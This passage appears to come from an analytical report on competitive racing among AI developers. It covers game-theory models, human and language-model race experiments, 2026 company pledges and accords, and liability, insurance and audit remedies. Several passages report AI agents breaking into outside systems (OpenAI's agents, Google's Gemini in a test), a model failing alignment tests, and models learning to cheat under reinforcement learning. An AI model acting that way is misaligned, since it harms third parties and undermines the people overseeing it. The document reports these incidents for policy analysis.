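If the companies followed a common rule, they would accept a month's delay in exchange for a risk reduction of just *r*, which is 0.25% with Gan's numbers. A racing company demands 8.3%. Of that, 0.25 points come from impatience, 0.5 from each company counting only a third of the risk that its speed creates, and the remaining 7.5 from the prize for winning.

The table shows the effect as Gan removes the causes one at a time. The 37-month figure comes from applying Gan's formula for the length of takeoff.

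| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts the whole risk its own research creates | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| They choose separately, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the reward for being early closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If the companies already count the whole risk, including the risk to others, it closes only 39% of the original gap. The average is 65%, but because the two causes multiply each other, there is no single correct way to divide the gap between them. If racing carried a 25% chance of disaster rather than 75%, the average would fall to 44%, and ignoring the risk to others would matter more than the reward for being early.

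These figures are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the value of κ that makes racing companies spend half their computing power on research. The prize therefore accounts for whatever the other causes can't explain. If takeoff lasted less than about 13 months, no value of κ would produce that behaviour. The common rule's near-total halt also depends on the assumption that companies lose only 3% a year by waiting. Even so, some reward for being early must explain much of the racing in this scenario, since impatience and disregard for rivals would not make companies race nearly so fast.

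The results suggest that one company's caution has a limited effect. If one of the three slows to the pace of the common rule, the others cut their research from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The chance of disaster falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a company that commits itself to caution, because in their model its rivals slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals slow down in response to a small amount of restraint only if the prize is large compared with their existing business, and otherwise they speed up.

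Gan also considers companies that publish every discovery immediately. No company could then get ahead, and each company's research would add to a danger that it fully shared, so they would all slow to the pace set by the common rule. Real companies publish late and keep some of their work secret, which restores part of the reward for speed.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

If the risk from the AI race is high enough, a company that trusts its rival to stop has a reason to stop too. People who think a pause is hopeless often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which that trust would give the company no reason to stop.

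Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, show where the dividing line falls. They write about two countries, but the reasoning also works for companies. Each side develops AGI at a normal or an accelerated pace. Whoever finishes first gets *A*, and the other gets *B*. If only one side accelerates, the slower one still has a chance *x* of finishing first, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both bear an expected cost *c* from the added danger. Accelerating alone is therefore worthwhile if

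(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

If finishing first is worth 100, finishing second is worth 40 and *x* is 0.3, the left side is 12. The race is then a prisoner's dilemma if the expected loss is 7 and a stag hunt if it is 15. In the stag hunt, two sides that trust each other can both keep to the normal pace.

Cooperation is possible even in a prisoner's dilemma if the two sides choose again in every period. Suppose the cost is 7, both sides threaten to accelerate forever after any breach, and accelerating doesn't affect profits before AGI arrives. The formula for this case implies that cooperation can last if the chance of AGI arriving in a given period is below 58%. A side that cheats probably won't win before the other responds, and after that both bear the higher risk.

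Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is much more pessimistic. Tan starts from the theory of real options, which treats an investment that a firm can postpone as an option with its own value. Uncertainty normally makes waiting more valuable, but Tan argues that the fear of losing an AI race cancels this effect and that a larger potential disaster would not restore it.

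Suppose deploying AGI costs a company $8 billion and has an 80% chance of working safely. Otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each of two companies $100 billion. The company that deploys first gets the whole value of success, and its rival gets none of it. Each company's expected loss from disaster is $20 billion whichever of them deploys, so this loss doesn't affect which role it prefers. Each would rather be first if success is worth more than $10 billion, but deploying has an expected profit only if success is worth more than $35 billion. Tan calls the range between these figures the suicide region, because companies there deploy at an expected loss. If a disaster cost each company $1 trillion, the lower figure would stay at $10 billion and the upper one would rise to $260 billion.

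The calculation is correct, but the only alternative to deploying that it considers is letting the rival deploy. The next table adds the possibility that neither company ever deploys, which has a payoff of zero for both. If both try to deploy first, each has a 50% chance of succeeding.

| Value of success ($ billion) | Deploy while the rival waits | Wait while the rival deploys | Both try to be first | Both wait |
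|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −12 | −20 | −16 | 0 |
| 40 | 4 | −20 | −8 | 0 |
| 80 | 36 | −20 | 8 | 0 |

If success is worth $20 billion, in the middle of the suicide region, the race is a stag hunt, and at $40 billion it is a prisoner's dilemma. At $80 billion, the companies are better off racing than not building AGI at all. If a disaster cost each company $1 trillion, the race would also be a stag hunt at $40 billion. A larger disaster can therefore deter companies from racing, provided that each believes the other might wait.

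Tan argues that the work of Abraham and colleagues describes the situation before a race begins, and that once the race is under way, a company has to assume its rival will go ahead. That may well be true, but then companies are racing because they don't trust each other, and verification could change that. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, verification would help only if each side could also punish a breach.

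The simpler model remains popular. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a single-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage.

### The assumptions behind the disagreement

Whether a company faces a prisoner's dilemma depends largely on what its leaders think they could lose. If they consider a disaster nine times as bad as winning is good, they would prefer to wait whenever the risk of disaster is above 10%, as long as their rival also waits. But a company that cares only about money can't lose more than it has. If its business is worth $1 trillion and the prize is worth $10 trillion, it would prefer to wait only if the risk were above 91%. So executives who fear for their own lives may face a stag hunt while shareholders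 who think only of their shares face a prisoner's dilemma.

Rivals can also disagree about the risk. If one company estimates a 20% chance of disaster and the other 2%, and both consider a disaster nine times as bad as winning is good, the more confident company will race whatever its rival does. The worried company then has no reason to hold back, since it would suffer the disaster anyway. Abraham and colleagues assume both sides see the risk the same way, which makes agreement look easier than it may be.

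Tan's result that the size of the disaster makes no difference also requires the danger to be the same whoever wins. Many AI developers believe that they are more careful than their competitors. Suppose a company in the last example thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance. By deploying first, it expects to avoid $10 billion in losses from disasters, which is more than the $8 billion that deployment costs. It would therefore rather deploy a system that earned nothing than let its rival go first. Tan calls this added motive a saviour premium. Both companies could have this motive, although at most one can be right that its system is safer. The premium grows with the size of the disaster, so the companies most worried about a disaster may hurry the most to deploy.

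The models also differ on what happens when another company enters. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool of resources among the companies, so a new one adds no computing power and increases risk only by shifting resources from safety to speed. Gan gives each new company its own computing power. With two companies, each spends 11% of its computing power on capability research, and the chance of disaster is 53%. With three, the figures are 50% and 75%, and with four they are 95% and 81%. These results assume that the total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of companies. If each company instead adds its own danger, the share spent on capability research can fall as more companies enter, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five companies.

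A merger would therefore reduce the risk in both models, but for different reasons. Merging two firms that share a limited supply of chips would mostly change how the chips are used, while keeping out a newcomer that would have built its own data centres would also prevent its research. Neither model includes prices, so neither can show what customers would lose if only one or two companies remained.

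Seeing a rival's progress is more useful early in a race than near the end. While AGI is years away, a company that inspects a rival and finds it far from finishing has time to be careful. Tan expects this to change when an inspection finds that the rival is almost ready. The company that is behind may then rush out whatever it has, because it expects to lose everything if it waits. The calculation for repeated choices also suggests that caution is harder to sustain near the end, because the threat of future racing is weaker once AGI is likely to arrive before anyone can carry it out.

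## How people, language models and AI companies behave in a race

The race models assume that each company works out its best move. Nobody can run an experiment on AI companies, but researchers can put people or language models into a simplified race with similar incentives and see what they choose.

### A race between pairs of strangers

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes an experiment in which people recruited online played in pairs as rival companies. Of the 471 recruits, 340 finished. In each round, both players simultaneously chose safe or unsafe development. A safe step moved a company forward by 1.0 and an unsafe step by 1.5. An unsafe step also earned more points immediately, 2.4 if the rival played safe and 2.0 if it didn't, compared with 1.0 and 0.6 for a safe step. From the fifth round on, each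 round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The company ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied companies split them.

A company that won or tied could lose everything it had earned if it had taken unsafe steps. The chance of this was the share of its steps that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, a winner that had taken unsafe steps in six of nine rounds had a 40% chance of losing everything. A company that lost the race kept its small round payments no matter how many unsafe steps it had taken.

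The table shows one player's average points in a nine-round race under these rules. In the last two columns, that player takes all the unsafe steps.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Always unsafe against a safe rival | One unsafe step against a safe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 99 |

With a 10% maximum, two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones, so the game isn't a race to the bottom. With the higher maximums, both would do much better by playing safe. But the slightest lead decides the race, as it did in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. A player whose rival always plays safe can therefore win the whole prize with a single unsafe step, at a risk of 7% or 10%. If the rival responds with an unsafe step, the two are level again, so whether the first step is worth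 the risk depends heavily on what the rival does.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play safe more often with a 90% maximum than with a 60% one, but they found practically no difference (0.03 standard deviations). People who took bigger gambles in a separate task didn't choose unsafe steps more often. The researchers later added the 10% group, whose members chose unsafe steps more often, by about a third of a standard deviation.

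The rival's previous move predicted unsafe play better. If the rival had just played unsafe, the odds that a player would also play unsafe were about 2.3 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. In another analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the link was much weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance. Some pairs may have settled into reckless play early on, which would make the players seem to react to each other's latest move.

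The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, a player's odds of taking an unsafe step were about 26% lower for each step further ahead they were (p = 0.048). This result is no longer statistically significant if the analysis leaves out what players did in the first round. Among players who had just played unsafe, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to do so again. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns after their planned tests had failed, and they warn against interpreting them as causal.

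The game also has no victims outside the race, and a setback ruins only the winner, so the experiment can't show whether a danger shared by all the companies would make people more careful. Players couldn't talk to each other, sign an agreement or lose customers over a bad safety record. But they saw every move their rival made, unlike AI companies.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven language models and compared them with the people in the original experiment. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe steps 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. Three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

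Each model also behaved more uniformly than people did. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns. All eleven occurred among people, but every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two, and in both, each side began with a safe step. Racing against copies of themselves probably made the models more uniform still. A model that tends to open safely faces a rival that does the same, so it has little to react to, whereas a careful person in the original experiment might have faced a reckless one.

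The people and models also had different habits, even where their averages were similar. The best predictor of unsafe steps was the rival's previous move for people and Claude Sonnet 5, the gap between the two companies for GPT-5-nano, and the maximum risk for two of the Gemini models.

An evolutionary model of the game, in which strategies that earn more points become more common over time, predicted people's behavior poorly. In Pham and colleagues' reconstruction of the model, unsafe steps should make up 98% of choices when the maximum is 60%, but only 2% when it is 90%. People behaved almost identically in the two groups.

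It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail on Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoff only 17% of the time. Larger models such as Claude Opus 5 probably do better. Still, if a model plays safe because it has lost track of the state of the race, its play is little evidence that it is cautious.

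A sentence of instructions could affect a model's choices more than its position in the race. In races with three to five companies, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe steps 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. When the instructions described the company's boss as fond of risk, it chose them 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. A company that asks a model for strategic advice may therefore get an answer that largely reflects the attitude toward risk in its own prompt.

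### Promises that depend on rivals

AI companies have written something like the players' response into their safety policies. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI allowed itself to lower its required safeguards if another developer released a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm this had happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

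Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 had a similar clause, under which the company would also urge the US government to act. In February 2026 Anthropic revised the policy again and dropped its promise to stop on its own if its safeguards weren't ready. It argued that if careful developers stopped while careless ones carried on, the world could become less safe.

The gap that FAR.AI found supports these clauses, since one company's strict safeguards prevent little harm if a rival's are weak. But the clauses also let the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards. If each company only has to keep its safeguards a little stronger than the weakest rival's, one reckless release could allow all of them to relax theirs. A company that wants to relax its safeguards also judges for itself whether it has met the conditions.

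Promises to slow down can have the same structure. In June 2026 Anthropic made a pledge that would apply only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary by a software developer, calls this a promise that Anthropic would never have to keep, since at least one rival was sure to refuse. That may be too harsh, because in a stag hunt a company that says it will hold back if others do gives them useful information. But a pledge that needs every company to join fails as soon as one stays out, even if the rest could have reduced the danger on their own.

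### September 2026: agreement in public

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive made a more definite proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that safety work could no longer keep up. He cited the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems, and asked every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to them. Amodei thought that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models then were too weak to reveal much about how AI misbehaves, but that current models would give researchers plenty to study in an extra year or two.

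His plan has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. That step is also the easiest for a company to take alone, because it slows the company down only a little.

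Rivals responded warmly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied "Dario is right", as Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports. But he added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would delay releases without slowing the race inside the companies. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing is hard to sustain because progress is hidden.

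That month OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost", as it later wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*. On September 28 it also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Reuters adds in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests.

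This is the clearest case of a company giving something up, because OpenAI had a finished product and didn't sell it. But a company can lose customers if its model deceives them or strays outside its task, so the decision may also have been good business, consistent with the ordinary market pressure that kept the travel agencies training their chatbots. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November and did best on Gray Swan's cheating test. Outsiders can't tell how much the delay contributed to that result.

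### The White House accord

On September 29, the day after OpenAI halted its model, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and OpenAI's president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside evaluator to check it again, and have a committee of independent directors oversee all three. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

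The accord creates no legal duties. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and self-policing. None of its four layers limits how fast a company may advance. If companies follow the accord, it could still help with a later agreement on speed, which would need evaluators who can see what happens inside each company.

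Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that several other technology executives, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella, attended without signing. Some of them run companies that don't train frontier models, so their decision not to sign may mean little. The absence of Chinese developers from the accord matters more for pacing, since their models are close enough to the American companies' models to worry those companies.

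OpenAI presented new products on the same day, including a personal assistant and other tools that act more independently. Basu reports that during Altman's speech, the *New York Times* published an article saying that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems.

Other companies had also been slow to report problems. KTVU's list of incidents includes a test in May in which Google's Gemini model broke into three companies. Google disclosed this in September, and only after the *Wall Street Journal* enquired. Self-policing works poorly if outsiders learn about failures only when a journalist asks.

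### November 2026: a delay and a proposed limit

On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for laws covering risk assessment, testing, embedded evaluators and limits on speed. He also announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. He said Anthropic wanted better security and alignment first, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. He added that no particular incident had prompted the delay.

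The company moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were due to follow, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller experiments continued, which will make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to help build more capable ones.

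Six weeks is a noticeable delay in this industry. At the rate METR measured, the length of task that a model can complete grows by about 30% in that time. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If the finished model is also six weeks late, the delay takes up between an eighth and a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead over Chinese models.

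However, outsiders can't confirm the delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, to protect its models from theft, in the prospectus it filed on October 26 before selling shares to the public. That disclosure makes the delay more credible, because a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors. The delay also had a commercial purpose, since stolen model weights would help a competitor.

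OpenAI responded within hours. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. They wrote that OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards, which is how a player in a stag hunt would describe the problem. But they gave no numbers or dates and didn't say who would enforce the limits.

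### What to measure

A limit on capability needs a yardstick. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested one about a week earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. If it gives the correct one a probability of *p*ᵢ at each of *n* places, its loss is

*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*

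and its perplexity is *e*^*L*. A model that always gave the correct word a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely words. Lower is better. On OpenAI's own test data, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and its latest models are below 0.8.

Pachocki argues that this number has tracked general ability through every generation of models, whereas ordinary benchmarks become too easy within a few years. OpenAI published its figures even though they show competitors where it stands. On December 4, Anthropic published its own in return. In the accompanying article, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the idea of shared measures but doubted that loss could serve as a limit.

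Kaplan's main objection is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks and are rewarded for good results. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives the figures Kaplan used for OpenAI's models. The capability score combines many benchmarks into one scale.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
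|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A rule that blocked models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was far more capable. Kaplan also expects that companies could manipulate the measure, and that a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Badly designed rewards in reinforcement learning can teach models to cheat, so the limit might make AI less safe.

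According to IT之家, Kaplan would instead combine several measures, including benchmarks of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and records of how much AI speeds up research. He would also have embedded auditors check the companies, and have the companies wait before using a new model to build the next one. OpenAI had already said that perplexity should be used "alongside other evaluations", so the two companies' positions are closer than headlines about the exchange suggest. Several measures are harder to cheat than a single number, but they also give each company more room to argue that it hasn't exceeded the limit.

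### Restraint or self-protection

Critics have long suspected that AI companies benefit commercially from warning about AI's dangers. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it was using fear to get rules that would favour it. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, reports the accusation but considers Anthropic's leaders sincere. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the risks worse, but objects to leaving the solution to a company that was winning the race and about to go public.

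Rules can protect large companies from smaller competitors because much of the cost of complying doesn't depend on a company's size. If testing, evaluators and waiting periods cost a hypothetical $100 million a year, they would take 1% of the revenue of a company with sales of $10 billion and half the revenue of one with sales of $200 million. Open-weight developers also can't monitor or withdraw a model that people have downloaded, so a rule that required either would prevent them from releasing open weights. These developers are the large companies' cheapest competitors, as Lindy's move from Claude to DeepSeek showed.

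Amodei had already criticised open models in July 2023, when he told the US Senate that their growth was heading down "a very dangerous path", according to Tech Trenches. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that in his September essay he also supports limits on chip sales to China and measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on a better one's answers. All of this would help Anthropic commercially, but it would also slow developers that might have weaker safeguards, so the motive is hard to infer from the policies alone.

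However, the laws Amodei wants would only partly protect leading companies from competition, because they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They would not cover developers that sell last year's capabilities at a low price, as many open-weight competitors do. They would most threaten new companies that want to catch up with the leaders.

Anthropic appeared to ask for weaker rules in private than in public. Tech Trenches describes a draft bill that the company had been showing to Congress, which leaked in October. The bill would have let the government ask a judge to halt a model only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It would also have overridden some state safety rules. Anthropic then said it would revise the part about state law, and in November Amodei called for federal rules that let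 states set stricter ones.

Delaying one's own work is harder to explain as an attack on rivals, because they can use the time to catch up. Amodei says that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably lost much of a several-month lead. He also argues that such choices put pressure on competitors through the market for employees. Anthropic asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and Amodei says those companies then become more interested in the same practices, which he calls a race to the top.

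If it works, it is an example of competition rewarding safety even when customers can't judge safety, because skilled researchers can. The evidence is Amodei's own account, though, and the blogger thezvi notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its safety practices. A more serious difficulty, which Amodei admits, is that a company has more influence over others if it is in the lead, but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Rivals may copy the leader's speed more closely than its caution.

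### Why the motives are hard to separate

Tech Trenches finds the timing suspicious, because Anthropic's warnings kept appearing close to product launches and fundraising.

| Date in 2026 | Safety statement or step | Launch or financing |
|---|---|---|
| September 12 | Amodei's first essay on pacing | |
| September 22 | | Claude Opus 5.5 released |
| September 28 | OpenAI halts GPT-6.1 Astra | |
| September 29 | White House accord | OpenAI's new products |
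| October 26 | Training delay disclosed | Anthropic's prospectus |
| November 9 | | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 released |
| November 19 | | Anthropic's shares start trading |
| November 30 | Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's proposed limits | |

But launches and financing were so frequent that almost any date would have looked suspicious. Of the 80 days from September 12 to November 30, all but four were within eleven days of an event in the right-hand column. The launches don't show that the companies broke their word either. Amodei had said that pacing didn't mean halting progress, and companies usually finish training a model well before they release it.

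It is also unclear from the share price whether investors saw caution as an advantage. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day the company announced the delay, but the index company MSCI was adding them to its global indexes that day, which forced many funds to buy them. Investors also already knew about a delay from the prospectus.

The best sign that rivalry matters may be that Anthropic wants a longer wait for the whole industry than it adopts alone. It waits 14 days before using a new model to build the next one, and asks Congress to make all frontier companies wait 60 to 90 days. If Anthropic would accept the longer wait provided its rivals did too, the difference between the two waits is the gap between the equilibrium and the joint-profit optimum. The prospectus likewise warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". But a company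 that wanted to look responsible without falling behind could also choose a short wait and call for a law it didn't expect to pass.

The events of 2026 don't show how much competition caused, because no one can observe how the same companies would have acted without rivals. Security failures, political pressure and Anthropic's share sale all happened within a few months, and any of them could have led to the same statements. The companies' reactions to each other don't show the effect of competition either. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in the same month that OpenAI paused some of its training, but it had presumably planned the release long before.

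Outside measurements could at least show whether the statements changed anything. METR's researchers worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, during which Amodei published his first essay. They estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed most of the speedup to Anthropic's own use of AI. The estimate predates the delay to pretraining, so a second visit in 2027 could show whether the company has slowed down.

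## Changing what competition rewards: liability, insurance, audits and agreements

The pledges AI companies made in 2026 did little to change what a company gains by moving faster than its rivals. Laws and contracts can change this by making accidents cost a company more, making skipped tests harder to hide, or stopping rivals from using a careful company's delay to take its customers.

### A firm can only lose what it owns

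Suppose a company worth $1 billion runs a system that has a 1% chance of doing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion. A disaster would bankrupt the company, but its owners would lose only the $1 billion it was worth, so their expected loss is $10 million. They bear 1% of the harm even if the law makes the company liable for all of it.

Suppose a safety measure costs $50 million and halves the risk. It would prevent $500 million of expected harm but save the owners only $5 million, so they have no financial reason to pay for it. Doubling the damages would make no difference, because the company couldn't pay the original amount. Economists call such a company judgment-proof, and Steven Shavell analysed the problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

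A company worth $1 trillion could pay the $100 billion, so it would save $500 million by adopting the same measure. Liability therefore works best on the richest companies, but even they may be able to avoid it by putting their riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets.

Courts also tend not to impose damages that would ruin a large company. Obsolete's *Anthropic Faces Potentially “Business-Ending” Copyright Lawsuit* describes a case over pirated books in which the maximum damages were hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than Anthropic was worth at the time. Judges often reduce such awards, and Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. The case was about copyright, but a company estimating what a disaster would cost it might expect similar leniency.

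One remedy is to make companies pay for the risk of a disaster before it happens. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes extra damages for smaller accidents that show a company was running a much larger risk. Suppose the $1 billion company also has a 10% chance of such a warning accident, and a court would then take everything it owns. The owners' expected loss rises from $10 million to about $110 million. A safety measure that halves both risks now saves them about $55 million, slightly more than the measure costs. But it is hard to prove how close a small accident came to being a large one. To award these damages after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, a court would have had to estimate damage that never happened.

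### What insurers can price

A law could instead require the company to insure for the full $100 billion. An insurer that knew the risk would charge at least $1 billion a year. The safety measure would reduce the premium by $500 million, so the company would adopt it. The insurance would have to be compulsory, because owners who expect to lose $10 million without insurance won't pay $1 billion for it.

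No insurer offers anything close to that amount. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of its sources said the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million would pay for only 0.3% of the harm in the example.

Insurers are better at pricing small, frequent failures than disasters that have never happened, because they have data only on the small failures. An insurer can measure how often a chatbot gives wrong answers, for example, and charge accordingly. In 2025, Armilla, a startup backed by underwriters at the London insurance market Lloyd's, began selling policies that pay out when an AI product performs worse than it did in initial tests.

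Shared models make even ordinary risks harder to insure. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year because of an AI error. If the errors are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will rarely see more than 130. If all the businesses use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer has no claims in most years and 10,000 in a bad one. The average cost is $100 million a year in both cases, but in the second the insurer needs to have $10 billion available. Some insurers prefer not to cover such risks. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover.

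Insurance can also make a company less careful. If the insurer can't tell whether the company tests its systems, the premium is the same either way, and the insurer pays for the accidents.

The American nuclear industry offers a partial model. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, plant operators buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, they must all contribute to a pool, now roughly $16 billion. Each operator therefore has a reason to care how safely the others work. A similar pool for frontier AI companies would make each company pay for part of the harm its rivals cause, but a disaster could still cost more than the pool held.

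### Paying someone to look for faults

An audit makes it more likely that someone will discover a skipped test. Governments may lack the staff to audit well, so *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield, 2019) proposes that private regulators do it. The government would set targets, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to meet them. Every AI company would have to hire one and follow its rules. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of checking, and the government could withdraw the licence of any that missed its targets.

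Companies might choose the most lenient regulator, as New York drivers did with garages that tested emissions, so how the government pays regulators matters a great deal. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models two ways to pay them. In the first, regulators earn a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. In the second, they earn a fee unless the government finds that they missed something they should have caught.

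An invented example shows why the bounty fails. A thorough inspection costs the regulator $3 million, while a superficial one costs $1 million and finds nothing. Companies learn which kind their regulator carries out, and they cut corners only if the inspections are superficial.

| How the government pays | Thorough regulator's profit | Superficial regulator's profit |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million for each unsafe company caught | −$3 million | −$1 million |
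| $5 million fee, lost if the government finds a missed fault (60% chance) | $2 million | $1 million |

The thorough regulator never earns a bounty, because its clients behave well. With the fee, it profits from being thorough as long as the government has more than a 40% chance of finding what a superficial regulator missed. A chance that high is plausible for faults that soon cause complaints, but much less so for a fault that might cause one disaster in twenty years.

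American states have started with simpler duties. The table draws on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

| State law | In force | Main duties for large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
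| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028 |

The fines are too small to matter much by themselves. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company at the law's $500 million threshold. The reports may matter more, because they can give injured people evidence for a lawsuit, help insurers set premiums, and reveal faults that an auditor missed.

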